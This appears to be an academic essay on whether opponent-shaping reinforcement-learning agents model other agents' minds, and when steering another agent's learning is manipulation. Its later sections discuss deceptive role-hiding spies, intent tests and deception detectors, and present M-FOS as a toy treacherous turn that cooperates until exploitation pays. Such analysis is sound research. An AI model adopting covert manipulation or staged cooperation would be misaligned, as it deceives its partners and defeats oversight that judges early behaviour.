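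Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022, *Planning with Theory of Mind*) criticise psychologists for treating theory of mind mostly as a way to predict what people will do. They compare this to saying that a theory of cooking is useful mostly for guessing what will come out of the kitchen. People also use what they know about minds to change what others think or feel, for instance when they teach, console or lie.

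In their example, Harold usually buys lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw it in the north lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace can correctly predict where he will go in two ways. She can reason that he wants Lebanese food and believes the truck is in the north lot because he saw it there, so he will go there. Or she can rely on a regularity that doesn't mention belief: when Harold wants Lebanese food, he goes to the last place he saw the truck.

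Now suppose Grace wants Harold to find the truck. He uses the south door only when the truck is in the south lot, so his use of that door predicts very well where he will eat. But urging him to use it would achieve nothing, because he would walk out and turn north. Grace has to know that he goes north because of what he believes about the truck. Then she can tell him to look out of the south window.

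Her task gets harder if she wants to keep the truck's location from their officemate Luke. She might announce that there are free T-shirts in the south lot, knowing that Harold wants one and Luke doesn't. Past experience would not suggest this plan, because nobody has ever sent Harold to a food truck by mentioning T-shirts.

Grace can also influence Harold by habit. If he smiles whenever she uses a certain phrase, and she likes his smile, she will use the phrase more often without needing any idea why it works. This is model-free reinforcement. Like other habits, hers would persist even if she no longer wanted him to smile.

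Ho and colleagues argue that a predictive model is unsuited to choosing actions and that a habit cannot predict anything. Theory of mind supports both prediction and choosing actions with a single causal model of how perceptions, beliefs and desires produce actions and feelings, though it takes more computation. They add that the model must be abstract and structured to be useful for planning. In their example, Grace is reasoning about Harold. "Harold wants Lebanese" is abstract because it leaves out how much he wants it and which dish. Telling him that the Lebanese food truck's food is poisoned and filling him up with pizza therefore count as the same intervention. The model is structured because the belief and the desire are separate parts, so Grace can change one and work out what follows.

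### Prediction networks and the south door

The networks that Raileanu and colleagues trained to predict a partner's next move are predictive models in this sense. DRON is closer to a habit, because the opponent network in its basic form learns only from errors in the agent's own action values. It learns which actions work well against which kind of opponent without predicting what the opponent will do.

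SOM is harder to classify. It represents the partner's goal separately from the partner's position, so it can predict what the partner would do with a different goal, much as Grace can with a different desire. But it has no variable for the partner's beliefs, and it uses the inferred goal only to choose its own moves, not to change the partner's goal.

Ho and colleagues' claim that predictive models are unsuited to choosing actions seems too strong for learning agents. The rule about the south door fails because Grace learned it by watching Harold choose doors for his own reasons. If she had urged him through that door on a few randomly chosen days, she would have found that urging doesn't work. An agent that learns from its own play collects this kind of evidence.

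Weis and colleagues' Predictive Policy Improvement works this way. After history $x$, the agent uses its predictive network to pick action $a$ with probability

$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto p(a \mid x)\, \exp\left(\beta\, \hat Q(x, a)\right)$$

Here $p$ is the network's forecast of the agent's own action, $\hat Q$ is the average return in simulated continuations, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the return counts. Apart from chance, the agent's past actions depended only on the history, which the network also receives. So no hidden factor can have caused both the agent's action and the opponent's reply, the way the truck's location caused both Harold's choice of door and his destination. Such an agent can use a purely statistical network to predict the effects of its own actions, if it has tried similar actions before. The network provides no comparable basis for judging the T-shirt lie. For learning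 agents, the difference between a good predictor and a theory of mind shows up in new situations and new interventions.

### LOLA's causal model

LOLA has a causal model of its opponent. Its shaping term measures how the opponent's next update would change if LOLA's own policy were slightly different. LookAhead uses the same model for prediction, adapting to the opponent's forecast step instead of influencing it. The model also has some structure, because the opponent's value function is a separate part of the formula, and replacing it gives the update of an opponent with a different objective.

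The fit is poor in other respects, because LOLA models weights and gradients, which are not abstract in Ho and colleagues' sense. In the example with $y$ and $2z$, two opponents behaved identically, but LOLA's calculation still depended on which of the two numbers the opponent stored. Grace doesn't need to know how Harold's neurons encode the north lot. POLA and LOQA come closer to her kind of model, because they describe the opponent by its policy or by what its actions are worth to it.

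LOLA also searches very little. Planning, as Ho and colleagues describe it, means comparing many possible interventions, including unlikely ones. LOLA compares its current policy only with very similar ones, and lying about T-shirts is too different from telling the truth to be among them.

A more serious problem is that the opponent model is part of LOLA's update rule. After training on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the agent is just a list of five probabilities. If these amount to tit-for-tat, the agent is identical to one hand-coded to play tit-for-tat. It seems more accurate to say that LOLA's training procedure models the opponent than that the trained agent does.

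### Belief shaping as half a theory of mind

D-BOS fits Ho and colleagues' description better than LOLA does. Sane and colleagues' theorem covers both methods with one formula, but in D-BOS the state the agent tries to change is a belief. The model is therefore more abstract, because a belief leaves out everything else about the observer's network. Bayes' rule gives the causal link from the agent's action to that belief.

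A theory of mind also needs a link from the belief to what the observer then does. Sane and colleagues provide one in their theoretical argument, which assumes that an observer averages its responses to the possible roles $z$:

$$\pi_{\text{opp}}(a \mid o) = \sum_z b^z\, \pi_{\text{opp}}(a \mid o, z)$$

The training algorithm doesn't use this formula. It relies on the belief critic, which learns which beliefs tend to go with high returns. D-BOS therefore has a causal model of how beliefs form but only a statistical model of their effects, which leaves it open to the problem of the south door. If the spies whom everyone trusts are mostly those who have not yet been on a mission, and these spies tend to lose because they have sabotaged nothing, the critic could learn that being trusted is bad for a spy. The critic also receives the agent's observation, which may contain enough of the game's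 history to prevent this particular mistake.

### M-FOS and the meaning of "implicit"

M-FOS learns the way habits form, by keeping whatever behaviour has been rewarded. But the way a network learns doesn't determine what it computes afterwards, and a network that has to cope with many different learners might develop a model of them without anyone building one in.

Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, found something similar in a simpler setting. They used PPO to train recurrent networks to play Overcooked-AI, a game in which two players cook and serve soup, and rewarded them only for soup. Each partner had its own speeds at two subtasks, preparing ingredients and serving, and the agent could choose at every step which subtask its partner worked on. The agent could not see these speeds, so it had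 to infer them from the partner's behaviour.

The researchers then trained simple probes to read the partner's speeds from the network's memory. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than a baseline trained on random data, but they became more accurate as the agent interacted with its partner. The probes were much less accurate for agents that had trained with the same variety of partners but could not assign them subtasks. The agents also did well with unfamiliar partners, including some that were faster or slower than any in training.

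Networks therefore seem more likely to represent a partner when they can influence it, which makes it more plausible that M-FOS develops a model of its opponent too. But the partners in Overcooked had fixed policies, so the networks never had to track how a partner was learning. They represented how often a partner could act, which is not a mental state. Nobody seems to have run similar probes on M-FOS. Probing it in the matrix games would reveal little, since it receives the opponent's five probabilities as input. The Coin Game would be a better test, because there M-FOS has to infer the opponent's state from a record of play.

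Researchers use "implicit" in several ways. Mon-Williams and colleagues mean that a representation emerges in a network without any special component or training target for it. Weis and colleagues say that M-FOS and similar methods implicitly learn to shape, meaning that these methods contain no formula for the opponent's update. This second usage describes the method and doesn't specify what the network represents. Psychologists call a measure implicit if it doesn't require the subject to answer a question, as when they time how long an infant looks at a scene.

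The sense used by Mon-Williams and colleagues is the most useful here because researchers can check whether an agent fits it. An agent has an implicit theory of mind if training for reward has led it to represent another agent's mental states and use those representations, although nobody designed it to. LOLA and D-BOS don't qualify because their designers wrote the model down as equations, but M-FOS might.

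Ho and colleagues' remark about habits suggests a way to test whether a shaper models its opponent. Researchers could change a trained shaper's goal without retraining it, for example by telling it that it now gains when the opponent defects. An agent with a usable model of the opponent could work out a new way to treat it, while an agent acting from habit would behave as before. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, a language model did treat its opponent differently when the payoffs changed, but it had trained on the new payoffs, so habit would explain the result equally well.

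### Do chimpanzees read minds or behaviour?

Psychologists have argued over the same question about animals for decades. In one experiment by Hare, Call and Tomasello, a low-ranking chimpanzee and a dominant one faced each other across a room, and an experimenter hid food between them. The low-ranking chimpanzee went for the food more often when the dominant had not seen where it was hidden. One explanation is that the low-ranking chimpanzee understood what the dominant knew.

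Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, replied that a rule about behaviour, such as avoiding food that a dominant has been facing, would explain the results just as well. In their view, chimpanzees form abstract categories of behaviour, such as "threat display", and use them to predict what others will do next, rather than merely memorising responses. Inferring mental states from behaviour would require these categories too, so the mental states add nothing to the explanation. Similarly, a deceptive chimpanzee could know how its own behaviour will affect another's without any idea of what the other believes.

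*Snipping or Editing?* sets out a version of this contrast by the philosopher Elliott Sober. On both accounts, the dominant's behaviour leads the subordinate to form beliefs about that behaviour. On the mindreading account, these lead to beliefs about the dominant's mind, which guide what the subordinate does. The rival account leaves out that step, which its supporters count in its favour.

Artificial agents make part of the dispute easier to settle, because researchers can test whether a network tracks its opponent's state or only summarises its moves. They can choose two different histories of play that leave an opponent with the same parameters. A network that tracks the opponent's state will treat these histories alike, while one that only summarises moves will treat them differently. Researchers can also give a fast and a slow learner the same history, which leaves them with different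 parameters. The network that tracks state will distinguish the two learners if it has other evidence of how fast they learn, while the one that summarises moves will treat them the same.

Passing this test would not satisfy Povinelli and Vonk, though. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS has to track five probabilities of cooperating. These are abstract facts about behaviour, and an opponent that learns by policy gradient without a value network may have nothing more mental for M-FOS to represent. The behaviour-reading explanation cannot apply to LOLA when it reads an opponent's parameters directly, because it then infers nothing from behaviour. But reading parameters is not mind-reading in the ordinary sense either, just as a surgeon's reading of a brain scan is not.

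Povinelli and Vonk wanted experiments in which the subject has to draw on its own experience. In their example, a chimpanzee learns that a red bucket over her head makes everything dark, while a blue one lets her see. She then sees people wearing these buckets for the first time. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she probably represents that person as seeing her, since she has never watched anyone behave with either bucket on. Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, replied that this test is open to their own criticism, and that researchers should study whether animals look for explanations of odd behaviour instead of asking them to predict it. Twenty years after his book *Folk Physics for Apes*, Povinelli wrote that his early optimism about experiments needed "considerable dampening".

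The philosopher Robert Lurz thinks a different test can settle the question. In The Montreal Review's *Mindreading animals*, he argues that mindreading may have evolved because it helps animals predict others who are seeing an illusion. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mindreading Animals* describes one of the experiments he proposes. A dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee learn that yellow bananas are real and orange ones are fake, but only the subordinate learns that a transparent red barrier makes a yellow banana look orange. If the subordinate understands how things look to the dominant, it should go for the yellow banana behind the red barrier, because the dominant will think it is fake. The reviewer objects that the subordinate might treat the red barrier as something that interferes with the dominant's gaze.

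A learning agent could meet one of these standards and fail the other. According to Lurz, Povinelli thinks that mindreading requires representing the hidden, internal causes of behaviour, which LOLA does. Lurz's own theory doesn't require an animal to represent inner causes, but it does require the animal to distinguish how things are from how they look to someone else, and LOLA doesn't do this. The estimated mode of D-BOS is meant to supply part of this distinction, since Sane and colleagues describe its extra network as inferring what each observer believes the agent can see.

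To pass the bucket test, an agent would need to apply its own experience to another player. SOM and D-BOS have a suitable structure, since each uses one network both to act and to interpret the other player. Suppose a red light switches off an agent's own camera, and the agent then meets an opponent under a red light for the first time. The agent would pass if it fed a blank image into the network when simulating the opponent. SOM as it stands would fail because it feeds in the true state of the game.

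### A minimal theory of mind

Zawidzki (2013), in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly*, calls the choice between full mindreading and mere generalisation about behaviour "surely a false alternative". Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, describe something in between. They observe that one can keep track of a thing by representing something simpler. For example, a person who has never heard of toxins can avoid toxic food by its smell. They ask whether beliefs can also be tracked by representing something simpler.

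Their answer is a relation that they call registration. An individual registers an object at a location if that is where she last encountered it, which roughly means that it was near her, lit and in view. Four principles connect registration with action:

1. Bodily movements are directed at goals, in the sense that they occur because similar movements have brought about the same outcome before.
2. An individual cannot act on an object that she has not encountered.
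3. To succeed, she must register the object where it really is.
4. If she registers it in the wrong place, she will act as if it were there.

Representing what Sally registers is enough for the Sally-Anne task. Sally registers the marble in the basket, so she will look there. Whoever makes this prediction has represented a relation between Sally, a marble and a basket, but not a belief. Like a belief, a registration can be incorrect.

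It also has a testable limit. Suppose Charly and Samantha are the same person, but Mitch doesn't know this. He may believe that Charly is in Baltimore without believing that Samantha is. Registration cannot capture the difference, because it relates Mitch to the person herself, whatever name he knows her by. Similarly, if a shaper with only a minimal theory of mind used two names against the same opponent, it could not represent that the opponent trusts one name and punishes the other.

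Butterfill and Apperly also distinguish a theory-of-mind ability from theory-of-mind cognition. A theory-of-mind ability is one that exists partly because using it brings benefits that depend on exploiting or influencing facts about others' mental states. A thief who acts only when she cannot see anyone's eyes has such an ability, even if she has no concept of seeing. Theory-of-mind cognition requires representing mental states, or at least simple stand-ins for them such as registration. An M-FOS agent that had learned to exploit people would meet the definition of a theory-of-mind ability, whatever its network represented. Whether an agent that had learned to exploit a naive learner would also meet it depends on whether the learner has mental states.

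To have minimal theory-of-mind cognition, a learning agent would need a variable that depends on what the other player has encountered, can be incorrect, and affects the other player's actions whatever that player's goal is. D-BOS comes fairly close during training. The observer's estimated belief depends on the actions it has seen and can be wrong about the spy. But this belief covers only roles, and the critic would have to relearn its effects if the observers' goals changed. LOQA falls short because it estimates what each action is really worth to the opponent and assumes the opponent acts on those values, so it cannot represent an opponent who is mistaken about them.

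Some of the evidence that Butterfill and Apperly cite against pure behaviour-reading in animals has a parallel in SOM. Scrub-jays that had stolen food from other birds later moved any food that another bird had watched them hide. Jays that had never stolen did little of this. Stealing apparently made a jay expect theft from others. SOM likewise had to learn both roles in the game with the switch and the door before it could interpret a partner in the other role.

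### Is it enough to represent a hidden state and change it?

The best argument that shapers model minds is that, like Grace, they track a hidden state in another agent and act to change it. This state changes with experience and determines what the agent does, but can't be seen in its behaviour at any one moment. Tracking and changing such a state goes further than Press and Dyson's thin version of theory of mind, in which a player need only credit the opponent with a strategy that can respond to his own.

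However, the argument also covers cases that don't involve modelling a mind. A doctor might alternate between two antibiotics because bacteria that become resistant to one tend to become vulnerable to the other. The bacteria have a hidden state, which is how common each gene is among them. This state determines how they respond to treatment, and it changes through a process that climbs towards higher fitness, much as a naive learner climbs towards higher return. The doctor uses a causal model of all this to steer the bacteria. LOLA's equations could describe her strategy quite well, yet nobody would say she attributes mental states to bacteria.

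She leaves out any way the bacteria could be wrong about something. The same gap is the most serious objection to counting LOLA as a model of a mind, because the state it tracks, such as a weight of 0.3 in the opponent's network, has no content that could be true or false.

One reply is that many weights taken together can amount to a claim. A Q-learner's parameters determine how much return it expects from each action, and those expectations can be mistaken. When M-FOS switches from tit-for-tat to defection, its opponent keeps cooperating because its policy is still suited to tit-for-tat. That is at least similar to Harold walking to the north lot. But it shows only that the opponent is in a state that can be mistaken, and that M-FOS benefits from it. To model the opponent's mind, M-FOS would also have to represent the mismatch between what the opponent has learned to expect and what M-FOS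 is about to do. In principle it could, since it has access to its own next policy, and representing the mismatch would make it easier to time the switch well.

Another objection is that the designers supplied the model, so they deserve the credit for understanding the opponent. This objection seems weaker, because Ho and colleagues define theory of mind by what the model contains and what it is used for, not by where it came from. If people were born with the idea that beliefs cause actions, we would still say they have a theory of mind. The objection is stronger when the model is only in the training code and the finished agent runs without it, as in LOLA.

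Finally, a shaper's model may not carry over to new kinds of learner. Weis and colleagues object that methods such as LOLA require rigid assumptions about how the opponent learns. Lu and colleagues trained a separate M-FOS agent against each type of opponent, so their results don't show that an agent could handle an unfamiliar type. Defenders can point out that LOLA did well in the iterated prisoner's dilemma against Q-learners, which break its assumptions, and that people also misjudge minds unlike their own. Both points are fair, but LOLA's success could reflect how well tit-for-tat does against many kinds of player. Grace's model is impressive because she can use it to invent something for Harold that she has never tried on anyone, and no shaper described so far has had to do anything similar.

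### What would decide the question for a given agent

Given the arguments above, three properties matter in judging whether an agent models another agent's mind. The finished agent, and not only its training procedure, should keep an estimate of the other agent's state. That state should be one that can be mistaken, such as a belief. The agent should also use the same model to predict the other agent and to steer it, because then it can pursue a new goal without learning a new habit. The table compares the main designs on these properties.

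| Agent | Keeps an estimate after training | The state can be mistaken | One model for predicting and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOM | Yes, of the partner's goal | No | Predicts only |
| Bayesian Reciprocator | Yes, of motives and beliefs | Yes | Predicts only |
| LOLA | No | No | Yes, during training |
| D-BOS | No | Yes | Partly, during training |
| M-FOS | Unknown in the Coin Game | Unknown | Unknown |

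SOM gets a "no" in the middle column because a desire, such as wanting a red coin, is neither true nor false. The Bayesian Reciprocator has the best claim to a theory of mind because it represents what Bob believes about Alice and can allow for his being wrong. Steering is the only one of the three properties it lacks, and it would have that too if it chose its actions partly for their effect on Bob's later beliefs.

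Researchers could fill in the table for M-FOS without building anything new. They would have to train it against several kinds of learner, test whether its memory tracks each learner's state, and alter that memory to see whether its behaviour towards the learner changes accordingly. If it also handled a kind of learner it had not trained against, habit would be a much less convincing explanation.

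## When steering another agent's learning is manipulation

An agent can exploit a learner without modelling its mind, so whether shaping is manipulation is a separate question from whether it involves theory of mind. Shaping researchers use "manipulation" loosely. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* includes manipulation in its definition of shaping, whether the other player ends up better or worse off. People who study manipulation define it more strictly, but they disagree on the criteria.

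### Definitions for agents that do not speak

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed definitions of manipulation, most of them written with people in mind, and found four recurring ingredients:

- Incentive: influencing someone raises the system's reward in training.
- Intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the influence serves an objective. This excludes accidents, such as a harmful action that an agent tries once while exploring.
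- Covertness: the target is unaware of how the system is trying to change its behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- Harm: on one recent definition that they cite, the target would have been better off on balance without the action.

They do not combine the four into a final definition, because each one raises problems. But none requires the manipulator to use language, so all four can apply to agents that only move around a grid or choose between cooperating and defecting.

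Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, which can also work without false beliefs. They report broad agreement that a deceiver intends to give someone a belief that the deceiver thinks is false.

Researchers still draw the boundaries of manipulation differently. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user cannot see. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, distinguish the ways one AI agent can change another's decision: persuasion by argument, deception by false information and coercion by threats. Work on games is often less precise. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report that 39% of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception.

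The table applies the criteria to two LOLA agents that reach tit-for-tat, M-FOS exploiting a naive learner, and an Avalon spy trained to shape what others believe about its role.

| | Two LOLA agents | M-FOS and a naive learner | Belief-shaping spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incentive** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Intent to influence** | Yes, in training | Likely, but needs a test | Yes, in training |
| **Covertness** | Doubtful | The learner cannot notice anything | Hidden role, known practice |
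| **Harm** | No | Depends on the comparison | To the other team, within the rules |
| **Deception** | No | Not if the learner has no beliefs | Depends on what observers come to believe |

### An incentive that naive learning ignores

Carroll and colleagues use a causal diagram to define incentives precisely. A system has an incentive to influence something if the diagram has a path from the system's actions, through that thing, to the system's reward.

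LOLA's shaping term is the product of these two links, so it is zero if either is missing. M-FOS has the same incentive over a longer period, because its reward covers many episodes of the opponent's learning. Carroll and colleagues warn that longer horizons give a system more opportunity to manipulate. A recommender cannot get someone addicted with one recommendation, but it might with many.

One precaution they discuss is to hide the incentive by training a system as if its outputs had no effect on the parts of a person that it should leave alone. A naive learner does something similar by default, because its update treats its effect on the other agent's learning as zero, whereas opponent shaping takes that effect into account.

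But naive learning leaves out only an agent's influence on what the other agent learns between updates. A spy trained with ordinary PPO still gains if its early moves make the resistance trust it later in the same game. Almost any agent whose reward depends on others has some incentive to influence them, so this criterion excludes very little.

### Testing for intent by guaranteeing the outcome

Intent is harder to establish. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a definition based on what the agent would do if the outcome were guaranteed. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not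 intend to destroy the car.

In simplified form, an agent with policy $\pi$ intends to cause an outcome $O$ if some alternative policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[U_{O = O_\pi}\right]$$

The left side is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative policy if $O$ still turned out as it does under $\pi$. The full definition also requires that no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the condition, which excludes side effects.

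A LOLA agent playing tit-for-tat against another gets −1 a round. If the other agent were certain to cooperate no matter what, the first agent would get 0 a round by always defecting. The inequality holds, so by this definition the first agent intends to make the other cooperate.

M-FOS meets the condition too. If all rounds count equally, the average scores of −0.51 for M-FOS and −2.14 for the naive learner imply that the learner cooperated in about 95% of rounds and M-FOS in about 40%. If the learner were certain to cooperate that often anyway, M-FOS could defect in every round and get −0.11. It cooperates as often as it does because it needs to keep the learner cooperating. But the learner's loss is like Alice's car. M-FOS's reward does not include the learner's score, so M-FOS would have no reason to play differently if a fine were certain to cost the learner the same number of points.

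These calculations assume that M-FOS is maximising its score and understands the effects of its play. Ward and colleagues also offer a test that does not require access to an agent's goals or beliefs. Researchers fix the outcome and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues apply this test to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. Some agents had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of such an agent, it still ran to the end, so collecting the coin was not its reason for going there. Agents that had trained with coins in many places stopped running to the end, which is evidence that they intended to get the coin.

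For M-FOS, the equivalent would be to pair a trained agent with an opponent that always cooperates. If M-FOS defected immediately instead of opening with tit-for-tat, its usual tit-for-tat phase was probably a means of getting the opponent to cooperate. Its scores against learners cannot show this, because those opponents' cooperation depended on how M-FOS had played.

With LOLA, the answer depends on whether we test the training procedure or the finished agent. The finished agent is a list of five probabilities, so it would keep playing tit-for-tat even against an unconditional cooperator. But if the opponent's cooperation were guaranteed during training and LOLA's model of the opponent reflected this, the shaping term would vanish and the agent would learn to defect.

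The test can also give the wrong answer. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. The added sentence probably revealed what the text was about, but a naive reading of the test would conclude that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. The test would also attribute intent to a thermostat, which stops heating if something else keeps the room warm. Ward and colleagues accept that the test covers a very broad range of systems and consider it more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

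Even where the test works, intent to influence does not distinguish benign shaping from exploitation. In another of their examples, a recommender earns reward whenever a user watches something. It can show something the user likes or something addictive, and both work equally well. In either case, the recommender intends the user to watch. Similarly, LOLA and M-FOS both intend the other player to cooperate, so that intent cannot explain the difference between them.

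### When the target has no capacity to notice

Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. In their view, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if the person agrees to it and coercion if not. Covertness matters to them because people who are unaware of an influence cannot consent to it and may fail to resist it.

Covertness does not help to distinguish good treatment of a naive learner from bad. A naive learner is unaware of M-FOS, as it is of everything else. It has no variable for another agent's aims, so it could neither consent nor object even if it were given M-FOS's whole strategy in advance. If the target's lack of awareness is enough to make influence covert, then all influence on a naive learner is covert, including that of a plain tit-for-tat program. A stricter definition, which requires hiding something the target could otherwise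 have noticed, would mean that nothing done to a naive learner is covert.

A more informative question is whether the shaper's advantage depends on the other player's ignorance. One of Lu and colleagues' experiments comes close to testing this by letting the opponent see M-FOS's next policy in advance. M-FOS still scored −0.71. If the opponent cooperated fully, its own score was about −1.6, compared with the naive learner's −2.14. M-FOS therefore keeps some of its advantage when its policy is disclosed. Getting an opponent to cooperate with an extortionate policy it sees coming, because refusing would leave it worse off, is closer to coercion than manipulation. The rest of the advantage came from defecting before the naive learner could react. However, the opponent that could see ahead also adapted much faster, so speed may explain part of the difference.

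In the standard version of LOLA, each of the two agents has the other's parameters and rewards, and neither has a hidden objective of the kind *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes. Each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner, but tit-for-tat does not depend on this mistake. It works best when the other player knows that defection will bring retaliation. By Smith and colleagues' definitions, tit-for-tat resembles mild coercion, since it makes defection less rewarding for the other player. Here the coercion is mutual and leads to an outcome that both agents prefer.

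Covertness may be a poor guide to manipulation even for people. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how European law should define AI manipulation, accepts covertness as a good proxy because more covertness should produce more manipulation on average. But it warns against tying the two together too closely, because the proxy backfires in some cases.

### Harm compared with what?

Under the definition of harm that Carroll and colleagues cite, an action harms its target if the target would have been better off without it. Two LOLA agents each get about −1 a round, instead of the −2 that two naive learners each get, so neither LOLA agent is harmed.

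Whether M-FOS harms the learner it shapes depends on what would have happened otherwise. A naive learner scores about −2 when it trains with another naive learner, so the −2.14 it scores with one version of M-FOS is a small loss. The loss is larger compared with the −1.52 that a naive learner scored with LOLA in the same paper. The version of M-FOS that Lu and colleagues trained with a genetic algorithm took much more than half of the gains, but it left the learner with −1.69, which is better than the learner would have done with another naive learner. If the baseline is a partner that cooperates fairly, both versions do harm.

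Carroll and colleagues run into the same problem with recommender systems. To measure how much a recommender has changed someone's preferences, one has to decide what counts as its absence. It could mean random recommendations, a competitor's service or no service at all, and choosing between these involves a value judgement. In a matrix game the baselines are at least easy to compute, but the payoffs don't determine which one the learner is entitled to.

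It is also unclear whether a naive learner can be harmed at all. Its score falls, and if it plays on someone's behalf, that person loses out. If it plays for nobody, "harm" may mean only that its score is lower than it might have been.

### Hiding a role

Everyone playing Avalon knows that two of the five players are spies who will try to mislead the others. The others know they are being influenced, but not by whom. Carroll and colleagues ask which kinds of ignorance should count, and doubt that any answer holds in every context. Avalon players have also agreed to the deception in advance, which is a good reason not to call it manipulation in any objectionable sense.

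An agent can also hide something without deceiving anyone. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, uses the term "dissimulation" for choosing actions that fit several possible goals, so that an observer cannot tell which one is real. Suppose an observer gives a player a 50% chance of being a spy. A spy that keeps this figure at 50% has concealed its role but has not given the observer a false belief. If the spy lowers the figure to 5%, the observer believes something false. On average, a BBM agent can lower the figure only for observers who are wrong about how spies play.

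The two belief-shaping methods also give agents different reasons to hide. BBM adds a bonus for concealment itself, while D-BOS uses only the game's own rewards, so Sane and colleagues expect a D-BOS agent to hide its role from adversaries and reveal it to allies. Under the test for intent, if the other players' votes were fixed in advance, their suspicions would no longer affect the game. After retraining, a BBM agent would still earn its bonus by hiding, but a D-BOS agent would gain nothing from it, which shows that concealment is a goal for the first and only a means for the second. Sane and colleagues present this as an advantage of D-BOS, but an agent that hides its role only when hiding benefits it will do so just when its interests conflict with the observer's.

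It is hard to judge from a trained spy's play whether the spy deceives anyone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), which is about language models, argues that whether a misleading action is strategic or merely reflexive depends on what the deceiver believes. It counts a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict what the system does. By this standard, one could call an Avalon observer suspicious if it votes as a suspicious player would. This requires checking the observer's votes, because the spy's win rate alone is not enough.

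If a naive policy-gradient learner has no beliefs at all, M-FOS cannot deceive it but might still manipulate it.

### Shaping as cooperation and as teaching

Much of the interest in shaping comes from its benefits. Foerster and colleagues consider differentiating through the opponent's learning step crucial for tit-for-tat and reciprocity to emerge. Zhao and colleagues take LOLA's success as evidence that self-interested agents with the right learning rule can reach socially optimal outcomes, without being made altruistic or given a shared reward. Even one-sided shaping can help the other player, as when a naive learner scored higher against LOLA than against another naive learner.

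A teacher steers a student's learning much as M-FOS steers another agent's. The state is what the student knows, the action is the next exercise, and the student's learning determines the next state. The teacher's reward comes later, when the student does well in a test, so a good teacher may choose an exercise that brings no immediate success because of what the student will learn from it. Carroll and colleagues reject the view that all intentional influence is manipulation. They give the example of reinforcement-learning systems that choose the order of maths exercises, which have an incentive to change students' beliefs and would be useless without it.

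If a teacher and an exploiter share the same structure, something else must distinguish them, and one candidate is the reward. A maths program that earns reward for test results has to help the student. If it earned reward for minutes of use, the same algorithm might pick exercises that keep the student from finishing. Another candidate is consent, since a student can ask someone to teach them mathematics. Disclosure also matters, because a student who finds out why the teacher chose an exercise can still learn from it, and may learn more, but a learner that found out when M-FOS was about to defect would stop cooperating before it did.

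A shaper is therefore not a teacher just because it gets another agent to cooperate. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes M-FOS as guiding a naive PPO partner in the Coin Game towards "socially optimal cooperation". But although the partner learned restraint, M-FOS did not reciprocate, and the partner finished with a negative score.

### When only one side shapes

*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) notes that training M-FOS against naive learners, which could not shape it back, commonly led to exploitation, while training two M-FOS agents to shape each other led to reciprocity. This suggests that exploitation is more of a worry when only one agent can shape the other. Many future interactions might be unequal in this way, if capable AI systems deal with simpler ones or with people.

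Equally matched agents can still end up in conflict. Two LOLA agents, which Willi and colleagues call arrogant, crash in the Chicken Game because each misjudges the other as a weaker player. This could happen even if both would have preferred to avoid the conflict.

M-FOS also provides a small, testable example of the treacherous turn, a worry in AI safety that a system will cooperate until it can gain more by stopping. M-FOS opens with tit-for-tat and later exploits the naive learner, but a single policy that maximises total reward produces both behaviours, so its goals don't have to change between them. Someone who audited only the early episodes would see fair play. The comparison is limited because M-FOS goes back to rewarding cooperation when the learner starts to defect, and its good behaviour is not a response to being monitored. Still, M-FOS shows that ordinary reward maximisation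 over a long enough horizon can produce a cooperative phase whose purpose is later exploitation.

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* acknowledges in its ethics statement that shaping can promote coordination but could also let an agent manipulate how others learn for its own advantage. Starace and colleagues argue that deceptive techniques developed for games transfer easily to fraud and disinformation, because they rely on the same ways of building and abusing trust. They propose four levels of safeguards for deception research, modelled on biosafety levels. A project's level would depend on what its methods could do rather than on what the researchers intend. This avoids having to prove intent, but someone must predict how a method that works in a game would work elsewhere. The D-BOS spies are weak evidence of transfer beyond games, because they trained with the same players they deceived.

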